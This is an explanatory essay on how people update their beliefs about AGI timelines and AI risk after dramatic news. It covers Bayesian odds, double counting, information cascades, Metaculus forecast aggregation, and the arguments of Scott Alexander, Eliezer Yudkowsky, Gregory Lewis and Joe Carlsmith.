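# Do people update badly on AI news? The argument over dramatic events and shifting AGI forecasts

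## What does it mean to update on AI news, and how can it go wrong?

Updating means changing how probable you think a claim is in response to evidence. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where a formula determines the size of the change, but people who follow artificial intelligence now also use it informally. When a company releases a new model or a scandal breaks at a laboratory, they say they have "updated" on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) will arrive, or on how dangerous it will be.

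Critics make two opposite complaints about these updates. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), argues that people change their minds too much after a striking event, when a sensible forecast would already have allowed for events of that kind. Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) is about people who update too late. They begin to worry about an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI only after trying a new model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, although they could have foreseen that models would get this good. Both complaints could apply to the same person, such as someone who ignored a trend for years and then panicked over a single release.

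### Prior, likelihood ratio and odds

Suppose someone gives a probability of 10% to the claim that AGI will arrive before 2030. That figure, held before the news comes in, is the prior. Written as odds it is 1:9, one chance for the claim and nine against. Then a laboratory releases an unusually strong model. Suppose a release this strong, this year, had a 60% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The release is three times likelier if the claim is true, and that 3 is the likelihood ratio. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

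odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

So 1:9 becomes 3:9. Three chances out of twelve is 25%.

The size of someone's jump is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of whether they reasoned well. A person who started at 50% and agreed about the ratio would go to 75%, and a person who started at 1% would end just under 3%, even though all three interpreted the news in the same way.

An impressive release can be weak evidence for the claim. Suppose a strong model had a 95% chance of coming out this year if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then barely above 1, and a 10% probability for the claim rises to only about 10.5%, even if the demonstration is astonishing. A surprising event can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If it had a 2% chance on one view and a 1% chance on the other, it will startle everybody, but the ratio is only 2.

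The same numbers settle what should happen if the year ends with no such release. The chance of that was 40% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, so the ratio is one half, the odds go to 1:18, and the probability drops to about 5%. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, gave a name to the general rule: today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, with each weighted by how likely it is to come about. With H for the claim and E for the evidence,

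P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

In the example, the release has a 24% chance overall, and 25% × 0.24 plus 5.3% × 0.76 equals 10%. Carlsmith's complaint depends on this rule, though the rule allows more foreseeable changes of mind than people often suppose.

### Counting one fact several times

People usually hear about a release more than once. The person in the example reads the announcement in the morning, hears a colleague's alarmed reaction at lunch, and finds a newspaper story about it in the evening. Each feels like evidence of about the same strength, so they triple their odds each time, from 1:9 to 3:9, then 9:9, then 27:9, which is a probability of 75%. But all three reports are about the same release, which justified only the first update, to 25%.

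This mistake is double counting, or treating several reports of one fact as separate pieces of evidence. To avoid it, a forecaster can take the release as given and ask how much more likely each later report is if AGI is coming before 2030 than if it isn't. A colleague who is alarmed by every release would be equally alarmed in both cases, so the ratio is 1. The ratio for the newspaper story is probably also 1, since newspapers cover big releases either way.

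A second report can still add evidence if the colleague tested the model and found an ability that the announcement had left out. That might deserve a ratio of 1.5, which would move the odds from 3:9 to 4.5:9, a probability of 33%. In practice, it is hard to know which colleagues have tested anything. Twenty excited posts may all go back to one demonstration video, and twenty dismissive ones to a single embarrassing failure, so counting each post as new evidence can push a forecast too far in either direction.

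### When agreement grows and evidence does not

Double counting is an error one person makes, but a crowd can produce something similar even when every member reasons sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes what happens when people act in turn and can see what earlier people did, but not what those people knew. At some point the best course for the next person is to copy the others, whatever that person's own information suggests. The result is an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it and agreement grows without new evidence.

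Their example was a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected it will lean towards rejection, and a referee at the third journal who knows of two rejections will lean further.

In an AI version of the worked model, people decide one after another whether to declare that AGI is near. At the start, the two answers are equally probable. Each person has a private clue that points to the truth with some fixed probability, say 70%.

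1. The first person has nothing else to go on and follows the clue.
2. The second person can infer the first one's clue from the declaration. If the second clue agrees, the choice is easy. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel and the second person tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both have declared that AGI is near, and the third person's clue says that it is far off. That clue cancels the first person's. The second declaration still counts for something, because a matching clue is a likelier explanation of it than a coin toss. So the third person declares that AGI is near, against their own clue.
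4. The fourth person knows that the third would have made this declaration with either clue, and so learns nothing from it. That leaves the fourth person exactly where the third was, and everyone later in the line is in the same position.

If each person's clue is right 70% of the time, the first two declarations that AGI is near together justify odds of about 3:1, or 75%. The odds should still be 3:1 after a hundred more people declare the same thing. An onlooker who treated just ten declarations as independent clues would arrive at odds of nearly 4,800:1.

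Bikhchandani and colleagues derived a formula that implies that when each person's own clue is right 70% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. This happens through a cascade, in which people follow earlier choices regardless of their own clues. Even when the clues are barely better than chance, a cascade has a more than 99.9% chance of starting within the first ten people.

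Such agreement is fragile because it rests on little information. A small piece of new public information, or even a suspicion that circumstances have changed, can reverse the whole crowd's opinion. A large, sudden swing in opinion after AI news may therefore mean that the event was strong evidence, or only that the earlier consensus was based on little evidence.

The model is a strong simplification in which people have only two choices and can't see each other's reasons. When people can see each other's clues, according to the paper, every clue adds to the shared information, and a long enough run of contrary clues will eventually change what people do. A forecaster who publishes "35%, and here is why" reveals much more than one who only picks a side, so cascades should be weaker among careful forecasters than on social media, though how much AI forecasters actually copy each other is an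 empirical question.

### How Metaculus turns forecasts into one number

Much of the data comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting website founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Anyone can sign up and submit a forecast, according to Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth*. Forecasters state probabilities directly, rather than buying and selling shares as they would on a prediction market, and the site scores them once the answer is known. Each question has written criteria for what will count as an answer, which is important for a term as loose as AGI. For questions about when something will happen, users spread their probability over a range of dates. People usually quote the median of the combined forecast as Metaculus's AGI timeline, meaning its forecast of when AGI will arrive.

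Metaculus describes its combined forecast, the community prediction, as a median of users' forecasts, weighted by recency. One version of the weighting orders the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 298 forecasters, the newest 18, or 6% of them, then hold about 43% of the total weight. This is meant to let the community prediction change with the news before hundreds of users come back and revise. But it also gives a lot of influence to the people who rush to the site after a dramatic release, and they may well be the people the release impressed most.

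The community prediction can also move without anyone updating, when forecasters join or leave. In an example from the site's guide, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. Bailey then withdraws, and the community prediction falls to 50% although nobody has changed their mind.

To limit copying, Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't bias the later ones. After that, forecasters see it unless they choose to hide it. The community prediction has a good general record. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.108, where 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always said 50% would get 0.25. That is some indirect reason to take the site seriously on AGI, but forecasters get far less feedback on a date many years off than on the questions behind that score.

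### Updating without calculating

Hardly anyone multiplies odds when reacting to AI news. Most people update informally, changing their beliefs by judgement while using the language of probability. Even Carlsmith, who thinks people should take the Bayesian rules more seriously, says that applying them "takes lots of taste".

The hard part is choosing the probabilities to put in. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* (2023) illustrates this with poker. A player who knows the rules and the deck can usefully work out the probability of an opponent's hand, but someone who has never heard of a card game has much less reason to trust any number they come up with. Forecasting AGI looks like the second player's situation. The 60% and 20% in the example above were made up, and no table lists the real values.

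The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a deeper doubt in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), which disputes the belief that an ideal Bayesian reasoner sets the standard for ordinary thinking, about AGI or anything else. Such a reasoner would have to consider every way the universe could be and simulate each one up to the present. Ngo sees this as a different activity from thinking, even though the two would reach the same answers with infinite computing power. Ngo does not object to Bayesian methods in statistics.

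Ngo illustrates how little guidance the Bayesian ideal gives with a dialogue in which Alice tries to become more Bayesian and Bob, who recommended it, keeps having to stop her. She offers to calculate her probabilities to as many digits as possible, and Bob tells her not to bother. She wonders whether to take seriously the idea that a demon is deceiving her, and he calls that a waste of her limited time. She proposes to stop testing her ideas by making predictions, since an ideal reasoner gains nothing from them, and he objects that she needs them to guard against her biases. By the end, Bob's advice rests almost entirely on common sense. Ngo thinks the Bayesian vocabulary often adds "an illusion of objectivity", and recalls a post in which someone derived a probability of extinction from AI of less than 1 in 10^200.

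In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Ngo argues more precisely that Bayes' rule suits cases where all the relevant hypotheses are already known and exactly one of them is true. Most of science, however, consists of building the hypotheses. Ngo concludes that nobody should be very confident about subjects such as superintelligence, which nobody has a sophisticated model of.

One commenter on the 2020 essay replied that Bayes' rule helps even people who never calculate, because it prompts them to ask what their prior was and how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The commenter thought people who ask this would probably end up better calibrated. Ngo answered that asking what one used to believe and what one has since learned is much older than Bayes, and doesn't need the theorem to justify it.

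The commenter seems to have the stronger argument about the mistakes described here. Ngo is right that writing "25%" instead of "somewhat likelier than before" adds no knowledge when the 3 behind it is a guess, but whether to multiply by that 3 once or three times doesn't depend on its accuracy. A reader who asks how likely the newspaper story was, given that the release had already happened, will catch the double counting without any figures. Ngo's objection is stronger when an AI result fits none of the possibilities people had in mind, because multiplying the odds on the old hypotheses will not produce the new one.

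## Why does Scott Alexander say that dramatic events should teach us little?

Alexander's essay appeared on the blog Astral Codex Ten in January 2024. It is mostly about terrorism, pandemics and scandals, and its only AI case is a boardroom dispute at OpenAI. The argument has four steps:

1. Rare disasters of a given kind happen at some rate, even if none has happened yet.
2. A careful person estimates the rate beforehand and decides how much prevention it justifies.
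3. When a disaster comes, it adds one case to the record and barely changes the estimate.
4. Policy should therefore barely change either.

### Terrorism, shootings and harassment

Alexander thinks an analyst before 2001 could have counted past terrorist attacks, seen that small ones came every few years and large ones every decade or so, and fitted a power law to them. On a power law, doubling the size of an event always makes it rarer by the same factor, so the curve also estimates how often attacks bigger than any so far would happen. Alexander supposes that it would have predicted an enormous attack about once in 50 years. The government could have asked whether it would wish it had spent more on counter-terrorism when that attack came. If so, it could have spent the money straight away. After 9/11 it could have rechecked the calculation and left the budget alone. Instead, in Alexander's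 view, the surprise made the United States overcorrect, to the point of invading Iraq over imagined terrorist plots.

The same reasoning can justify more worry before an event. Alexander expects terrorists to set off a nuclear weapon once every century or two, and he thinks people should be much more concerned about it now. Carlsmith makes a similar case for worrying about AI in advance.

Estimating the rate is harder than the example suggests. The 9/11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest attack (Clauset and Woodard, 2012, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*), so an analyst in the 1990s would have had to extend the curve far beyond the data. The rate was uncertain even with 9/11 in the record. Dumé (2005), in *Global terrorism follows a power law*, reported that two research students had fitted a power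 law to more than 19,900 attacks between 1968 and 2004, and that their results suggested another attack comparable to 9/11 could come within seven years. Alexander offered 50 years only as a placeholder, perhaps with the United States alone in mind, but a government would spend very differently depending on which figure it planned for. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who knows earthquake statistics, warned that curves fitted to small earthquakes often fail badly for the largest, which may have different physical limits.

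Alexander's argument is stronger when there are many past cases. There have been over a hundred mass shootings by any standard, and after each one people argue about whether the killer came from their own political side or the other. Alexander suggests tallying all of them every five years and ignoring news of the latest one. Adding one shooting to a hundred can't change any group's share by more than about one percentage point.

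In the harassment example, Alexander starts from surveys in which about 5% of people admit to having sexually harassed someone, and he doubles that figure because people have reasons to lie. A community of 10,000 would then contain about 1,000 harassers. A community with only 300 harassers would also produce a news story about one of them, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the story should change nobody's opinion of the community. Alexander adds that with 1,000 harassers, some cases will be very bad and the community will mishandle at least one.

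A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave an example that this reply doesn't cover. If several chapter leaders of a model aeroplane club had drugged and blackmailed members, and the club had repeatedly silenced people who tried to report it, that would be evidence about how the club is run. A healthy club is much more likely to have a single harasser than an organised cover-up.

### The lab-leak calculation

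Alexander opens the essay by asking whether it matters if COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, and answers with a calculation. Before the pandemic, a forecaster gives even odds to two theories. The chance that a lab leak causes a pandemic is 33% per decade under one theory and 10% under the other. The forecast for any decade is the average, 21.5%, which Alexander gives as 21%.

If investigators confirm a leak, the odds on the theories become 33:10, or about 77% to 23%. The forecast for the next decade is then 77% of 33% plus 23% of 10%, or just under 28%. Alexander gets 27.5% because he rounds slightly differently. If the decade passes without a leak, the odds become 67:90, or about 43% to 57%, and the forecast drops to about 20%. Someone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% would probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin of COVID-19 hardly matters to the decision.

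The result depends heavily on the forecaster's starting point. The table adds two more. One comes from a commenter on Astral Codex Ten. The other uses invented numbers to illustrate a sceptic who thinks leaks are almost certainly negligible.

| Starting beliefs about the rate per decade | Forecast at first | After a confirmed leak | After no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander: 50% on a rate of 33%, 50% on 10% | 21.5% | 27.7% | 19.8% |
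| Commenter: 10% on a rate of 90%, 90% on 10% | 18% | 50% | 11% |
| Sceptic: 5% on a rate of 33%, 95% on 0.1% | 1.7% | 31% | 1.2% |

The sceptic's forecast rises about eighteenfold and ends up higher than that of Alexander's forecaster. A leak is so unlikely under the 0.1% theory that seeing one almost rules that theory out, and the sceptic then puts almost all their confidence in the 33% theory.

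The commenter's forecaster began at nearly the same forecast as Alexander's, yet jumped by 32 points instead of 6. A short formula explains the difference. After one event, each theory's weight is multiplied by its rate and divided by the old forecast, which gives

new forecast = old forecast + (variance of the possible rates ÷ old forecast)

The variance is the average squared distance between the possible rates and the old forecast, so it measures how unsure the forecaster was about the rate. In Alexander's example, it is 0.0132, and 0.0132 ÷ 0.215 is about 6 points. In the commenter's example, it is 0.0576, and 0.0576 ÷ 0.18 is 32 points. Alexander's conclusion therefore holds only for people who already took the risk seriously and had a fairly definite idea of its size.

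In a footnote, Alexander says that people who thought a leak very unlikely should first doubt that one happened. An eyewitness report is enough to establish that a yellow car drove past, but not that a UFO did. Suppose the evidence is five times more likely if COVID-19 came from a laboratory than if it didn't. The sceptic's probability that a leak occurred then rises from 1.7% to about 8%, and the forecast for the next decade rises only to about 3.7%. That forecast would reach 31% only if the leak were proven.

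Alexander calls this strategy mathematically correct but "obviously dangerous and prone to misfire". A sceptic who dismisses each report separately and never adds them up could miss a real change. Alexander later favoured an animal origin for the pandemic by 90-10, according to The Money Illusion's *What do the smartest people think?*. At those odds, the forecaster who began at 21.5% would end at about 20.6%.

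### What Alexander concedes

Alexander lists several exceptions. Some are practical. New Orleans needs aid after a hurricane even if nobody's estimate of hurricane risk has changed, and a disaster may remind people to update an old model with years of neglected data. Other exceptions concern what an event reveals. If the group behind an attack had only just taken up terrorism, more attacks would be likely, because the record of past attacks wouldn't reflect the group's new policy. If King Charles turned out to be a lizardman alien, people should become more suspicious of Joe Biden. And a spouse who cheats at the first opportunity will probably do it again, which has little to do with the general rate of infidelity.

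The lizard exception applies to many ordinary people. Someone who had never considered a lab-leak pandemic, or had dismissed the idea as science fiction, is in much the same position as the sceptic in the table, so a confirmed case should change their mind.

Alexander's largest concession is that dramatic events can change politics even when they teach people little. After reports in 2017 that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had abused women, #MeToo became a mass campaign against sexual abuse. Alexander argues that insiders learned little from the reports, because they already knew that abuse was widespread in Hollywood, and many knew about Weinstein. But the reports made this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew that everyone else knew, and so on. People who had long wanted to act could now expect others to join them, and more people support a campaign when they expect it to win,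 which helps it win. The reports served as a Schelling point, something people can rally around without arranging it beforehand.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that abuse in Hollywood had been common knowledge for years, citing a joke about the casting couch in the musical *The Producers*. But people who laugh at that joke won't necessarily support an accuser, and an accuser needs to know that people will.

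Using a scandal this way can also lead to reforms that are too narrow. Another commenter had concluded from the Catholic Church's abuse scandals that something was uniquely wrong with the Church, and later read that some public school districts had also hidden allegations and moved teachers elsewhere. The commenter now thinks a reform aimed only at Catholics would not address the general problem. Alexander advises activists to use the moment after a dramatic event, but to settle their own views long before it.

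### What readers objected to

Many comments on Astral Codex Ten dispute the second step, in which a careful person has already estimated the rate. One reader said people have warned about bee populations for decades. Most people can't investigate every such warning, the reader argued, so it is reasonable to ignore this one until something goes badly wrong and then change one's mind a great deal. Another reader suggested adding "When Your Priors Are Well Calibrated" to the essay's title.

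This also explains why insiders and outsiders can react differently to the same news without either being irrational. A Hollywood agent may have learned nothing new from the news of Weinstein's conduct, while a newspaper reader learned a lot. Alexander says that a lab leak would matter for convincing "stupid people", but many of the people it would convince are busy rather than stupid.

Several commenters disputed the assumption that events are independent. The Columbine school shooting gave later killers a plan to copy, and organisations that pay for terrorism may see a successful attack as a reason to pay for another. An event can also make repeats less likely, as when airlines locked cockpit doors after 9/11 and passengers learned to resist hijackers. This weakens one of Alexander's main pieces of evidence, that terrorism continued at about the same rate after 2001 as before. Security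 efforts also expanded vastly after 2001, and nobody knows what the rate would have been otherwise. Alexander's exception for a group that changes its policy could also cover copycats, but it would then apply to many more events than the essay implies.

The first event of its kind can also show that the model was wrong. One reader argued that the PLO and the IRA used limited violence to support political demands, while the 9/11 attackers seemed to want to kill as many people as possible. If so, the earlier attacks were a poor guide to the later one. This objection seems stronger for 9/11 than for mass shootings, where any new case joins a hundred others.

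Other readers said that a confirmed leak would barely change their estimate of future leaks but would greatly reduce their trust in the officials and journalists who had dismissed the idea. Alexander's calculation doesn't address the trustworthiness of those people, which needs its own prior and likelihood ratio. They would have publicly dismissed the theory whether or not it was true, so the dismissals are evidence about the officials' honesty only to the extent that the officials knew better.

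One commenter offered evidence that people react too little to news. When a company announces good results, its share price tends to jump and then keep drifting upwards, which suggests that investors didn't respond fully at first. This may not apply to people who post about a shooting, since they usually don't lose money when they are wrong, as professional investors do. Alexander doesn't measure how much people's beliefs change after dramatic events, and some commenters doubted that they change much, because they thought most people treat each shooting as further proof of what they already believed.

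### Opposite lessons from FTX and OpenAI

Alexander belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the essay is partly about its own scandals. In 2022 FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the movement's major donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in a fraud. A year later, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for a lack of candour, without making its evidence public. Altman was soon back in charge, with a new board. Alexander compares the lessons people drew from each:

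| After FTX | After the OpenAI board crisis |
|---|---|
| Speak up early about a deceptive chief executive, even without proof | Accuse a chief executive only with proof |
| Companies need strong boards | Boards that are too strong are dangerous |
| In a scandal, stay quiet until a good lawyer says otherwise | Get your side of the story out immediately |
| Do the right thing and don't try to be clever | Play corporate politics or lose |

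Someone who learned each lesson as thoroughly as possible would swing back and forth between opposite mistakes. Alexander thinks people can only work out how suspicious to be of a chief executive by looking at many cases.

The two cases may not be different points on one scale, however. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought the OpenAI board was weak, since it lost. In this commenter's view, the two crises together show that a weak board is better than none but will lose to whoever controls the money. Another drew a single lesson from both, that effective altruists "aren't very good at reasoning about or acting on institutions". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* also doubted that a happy medium was the right lesson, arguing that AI and digital currencies involve different kinds of risk. This objection seems less convincing, because the OpenAI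 dispute was about whether to trust an executive, not about a failure of AI.

The most awkward question in the comments was how many billion-dollar frauds motivated by effective altruism Alexander had expected per decade before FTX. The essay doesn't give an estimate. A commenter on *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe* argued that people should expect fraud in unregulated finance, but admitted that most hadn't expected it from Bankman-Fried. By Alexander's own reasoning, people who had never allowed for such a fraud should have updated a lot.

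### Which AI news has a steady rate?

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument nine years earlier in "Against Recent Events" (Econlib, January 2015). He thinks recent events look small next to the whole of human history, and that demagogues wait for events to go their way and then claim the events prove their point. He allows for a few exceptions each century, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall, and says even the result of a bet doesn't show much. This advice is useful on subjects with centuries of evidence, such as war or immigration, but less useful on modern AI, where much of the relevant evidence is itself recent.

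Alexander's version needs only a record long enough to estimate a rate, and such a record exists for some kinds of AI news. Chatbots give dangerous advice, employees leak confidential material, and companies fall out with their boards. Someone who expects several such incidents a year should hardly react to the next. But the rate has to be adjusted for how much people use the systems. If ten times as many people use chatbots this year, ten times as many bad conversations will make the news even if the systems are no worse.

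In Alexander's account, terrorist attacks happen at a steady rate, so the chance of another is about the same after an attack as before it. A jump in AI capabilities is different because it lasts. Once a laboratory builds a model that can do a week's programming unaided, that ability is there to stay, and the next model will probably improve on it. How much people learn from the jump depends on the trend they expected. Someone who predicted this ability for this year learns little when it arrives, while someone who predicted it for 2035 learns that progress is faster, or the task easier, than they thought.

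### When a predicted harm has not come

Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten essay, *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, is about how to react when nothing happens. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine, ignores further warnings at 250 mg and 500 mg, decides that the doctor is a fraud, and dies after taking 1,000 mg. Alexander argues that the doctor was warning that each dose might be dangerous, not predicting that it would be.

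Alexander gives an example from the war in Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon that the United States supplies has a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a tactical nuclear weapon, while on the other the chance is zero. If someone starts out thinking the two theories are equally likely, three deliveries without a nuclear attack should lower their probability for the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. Alexander calls this another version of the argument about dramatic events.

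Alexander applies this to the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on testing the largest AI models for safety. Critics said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10^23 calculations, then 10^24, and had been wrong both times, so nobody should listen to them about 10^25. Alexander replies that AI will become dangerous at some level of ability and nobody knows which, so it makes sense to keep checking.

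Alexander accepts that some repeated warnings deserve to lose credibility. His example is an imaginary pundit, Penny Panic, who predicts before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. He sees no reason for that risk to rise with each election, the way a drug's risk rises with the dose, so he thinks people should start with a fixed chance and judge Penny by the probabilities she gives. Three safe elections barely count against her if she says 2% each time, but if she says 90%, and the alternative is a chance close to zero, they reduce the odds that she is right a thousandfold.

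One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked when someone who believes an event is inevitable should give up that belief. Another gave the example of a person who is 99% sure that something will happen within 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. After 500 days without the event, that person should still be about 98% sure, and the odds reach 50:50 only after 990 days. A reply that appears to be Alexander's made a similar point about Fidel Castro. If Castro had lived to 110, people would have had little reason to think him immortal, though they would have had to consider it if he had reached 150.

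Castro's case is easy because there are tables of how long people live. Asked about AI, which has no such table, one reader answered that the calculation is the same but it isn't clear what to measure. If the danger depends on computing power, we can learn little from ten years of safe small models about a model trained with a hundred times as much of it. Another reader objected that the argument assumes AI must eventually become dangerous, which sceptics deny. Alexander says only that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists by the year 2500. That is a reasonable basis for testing new models, but it gives little support to any particular date.

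## Is it a mistake to change your mind in a predictable direction?

In May 2022 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that could chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. The forecasting site Metaculus had a question on when the first "weakly general" AI would appear, defined as one system that could pass a kind of Turing test, score well on the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and play video games. The median date moved sharply earlier, from January 2032 on 21 April to January 2029 on 19 June, according to *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post whose author kept checking the site.

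The median had already dropped once that spring, from the 2040s to 2033 within about a week in April. Scott Alexander linked that earlier drop to the announcements of the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, which changed how researchers thought about model size and training data. He also worried about an information cascade, because an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky had just frightened many people who follow AI risk.

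Yudkowsky thought the forecasters were years late. After the April drop, he wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means watching other people update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that you jumped ahead of six years earlier. After Gato, he complained that people had waited for "an obvious whack on the head" when they could have worked out the conclusion for themselves.

### How forecasters answered

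Much of the argument took place in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), a post attacking Yudkowsky's remarks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AGI, partly agreed with Yudkowsky. He argued that Gato only combined previously published components, so Metaculus's forecast should have moved earlier. But he found Yudkowsky obnoxious, and he thought outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over either Yudkowsky or himself.

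David Johnston, one of the forecasters on the question, said he moved from 2034 to 2026 because Gato removed his main doubt, which was whether anyone would bother to build a single system that handled both language and games. Researchers might have found the combination dull and left it until long after it was feasible, but Gato did exactly those tasks. Somebody who had foreseen every advance in AI since 2016 could still have learned from Gato that researchers would choose to build such a system. A drop on this question is therefore weak evidence that forecasters had changed their minds about AGI in general.

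The median could also have fallen sharply because new forecasters joined, even if hardly any existing ones changed their predictions. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) noticed that about 60 people had joined the question within a few days in April, raising the total by around 20%. Under the recency weighting described earlier, 60 newcomers to a question with 300 forecasters would hold more than 80% of the weight if nobody else revised their forecast.

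The Metaculus forecast also hadn't moved in only one direction. The same commenter pointed out that it was 2032 in November 2020, before it moved to later dates. By December 2022 it was October 2027, and in July 2026 it was still September 2027. The site's forecast for a more demanding "general AI" moved in both directions within months, from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September and later back to 2038.

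Jotto999 had a different objection, that Yudkowsky claimed to beat forecasters who publish their numbers but didn't publish his own. A forecasting record needs unambiguous predictions made in advance, with probabilities, and enough of them to rule out luck. Otherwise a pundit who always predicts trouble can take credit for every recession. Yudkowsky had said elsewhere that he feared his stated probabilities would be "stupider" than his intuitions. In the comments he claimed the second drop as a successful prediction, because his April remark had implied that the median would fall again within three years. Another commenter answered that if it hadn't fallen, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten the remark.

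Yudkowsky had made one bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard that year. This favours Yudkowsky, but only by a likelihood ratio of 2, since he had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Jotto999 seems right that so little evidence can't establish who is the better forecaster. It also doesn't show that the Metaculus forecasters were reasoning well.

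### Why a rational forecast can drift

Yudkowsky contrasted the crowd's predictable updates with the "random epistemic walk" of a sane person. Alexander had been puzzled by a similar pattern in a Metaculus forecast about the war in Ukraine, which fell almost every day. If a share price did that, traders would bet against it until the pattern disappeared. Gregory Lewis replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that a rational forecast often drifts, and Alexander accepted the correction in *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022).

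Conservation of expected evidence fixes only the average of the later probabilities. A forecast may be very likely to edge down, provided that a small chance of a big jump upwards balances it. A reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis by Simon M, gave a clean example. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and the question is whether a zero will come up. The probability starts at 65%. With no zero it is 61% after one day, 57% after two, 34% after six and 10% after nine. On the first day there is a 10% chance of jumping to 100% and a 90% chance of slipping to 61.3%, and

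0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 61.3% = 65%

A forecaster who spotted the trend in advance and went straight to zero would be wrong 65% of the time.

Forecasts on any question with a deadline, such as whether AGI will arrive before 2030, can behave like this. But if the question is when AGI will arrive, and the chance is a constant 5% a year, the median date is always about 13 or 14 years away, so each year without AGI moves it a year later. The passage of time can therefore explain a slow drift to later dates, but not the shifts to earlier dates in 2022.

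The rule about averages holds for probabilities and means, but a median date need not follow it. Suppose a forecaster gives a one-third chance each to 2030, 2040 and 2100. The median is 2040. If the forecaster is about to learn the true date, that date will become their new median, and its expected value is nearly 2057.

Lewis argued that forecasts often drift even without deadlines. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Someone who believed that figure should have expected news to favour Macron more often than not. If good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, good news must be twice as likely as bad for the average forecast to stay at 60%. Several good reports in a row would produce a steady rise.

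The strength of this tendency depends on the evidence, though. Suppose each clue has a 70% chance of pointing to the truth, whichever way the truth lies. A forecaster at 60% then has only a 54% chance of moving up next, while one at 90% has a 66% chance. Lewis's point is therefore a much better excuse for a steady climb by someone who was already confident than for one by someone who began near even odds.

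Lewis also explained how a bad forecaster can look prescient. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, while an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the crowd gradually moves towards the overconfident forecaster, who seems to have been ahead of everyone. But the tenth event doesn't happen, and the penalty for that miss leaves the overconfident forecaster with a Brier score of 0.098 over all ten questions, worse than the crowd's 0.090. So other people coming round to your view is poor evidence that you forecast better than they do, particularly while few of the questions have been settled.

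A commenter on Lewis's essay thought this went slightly too far. Slow updating is common, and slow updaters drift more than good ones, so drift is still some evidence of slow updating. The commenter guessed a likelihood ratio of about 2, but admitted that the number was made up. With that ratio, someone who began with even odds that Metaculus was updating too slowly would become 67% confident that it was.

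Simon M tested whether forecasters update too slowly on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. If they do, a rise on one day should tend to be followed by another. In general, changes tended to reverse instead, probably because forecasts on little-used questions are noisy and get corrected. The questions with the most predictions showed slight momentum from one day to the next, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, and none over two days. This is reassuring about how Metaculus absorbs daily news, but it is barely relevant to Yudkowsky's complaint, which was about a six-year delay on a question whose answer is a date.

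### Worrying before the news arrives

Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* agrees with Lewis about the mathematics and makes the fullest case for updating early anyway. Carlsmith says he has updated too late himself.

His main example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote in 2023. Someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should be

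0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But a model several years away doesn't feel frightening. When the person imagines a scary GPT-6, they guess 20% instead of 50%, so they say 18% today. Then the model comes out, they try it, and they jump to 50%. The person who said 42% also goes up to 50%, but knew this would probably happen. The person who said 18% should have gone up only to 20% by their own figures.

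Carlsmith shows the inconsistency with a bet. Suppose a buyer offers this person $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and the sale goes ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. The person agrees, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them by then. But if GPT-6 is scary smart, the ticket will be worth $50 to them, and they will have to sell it for $30.

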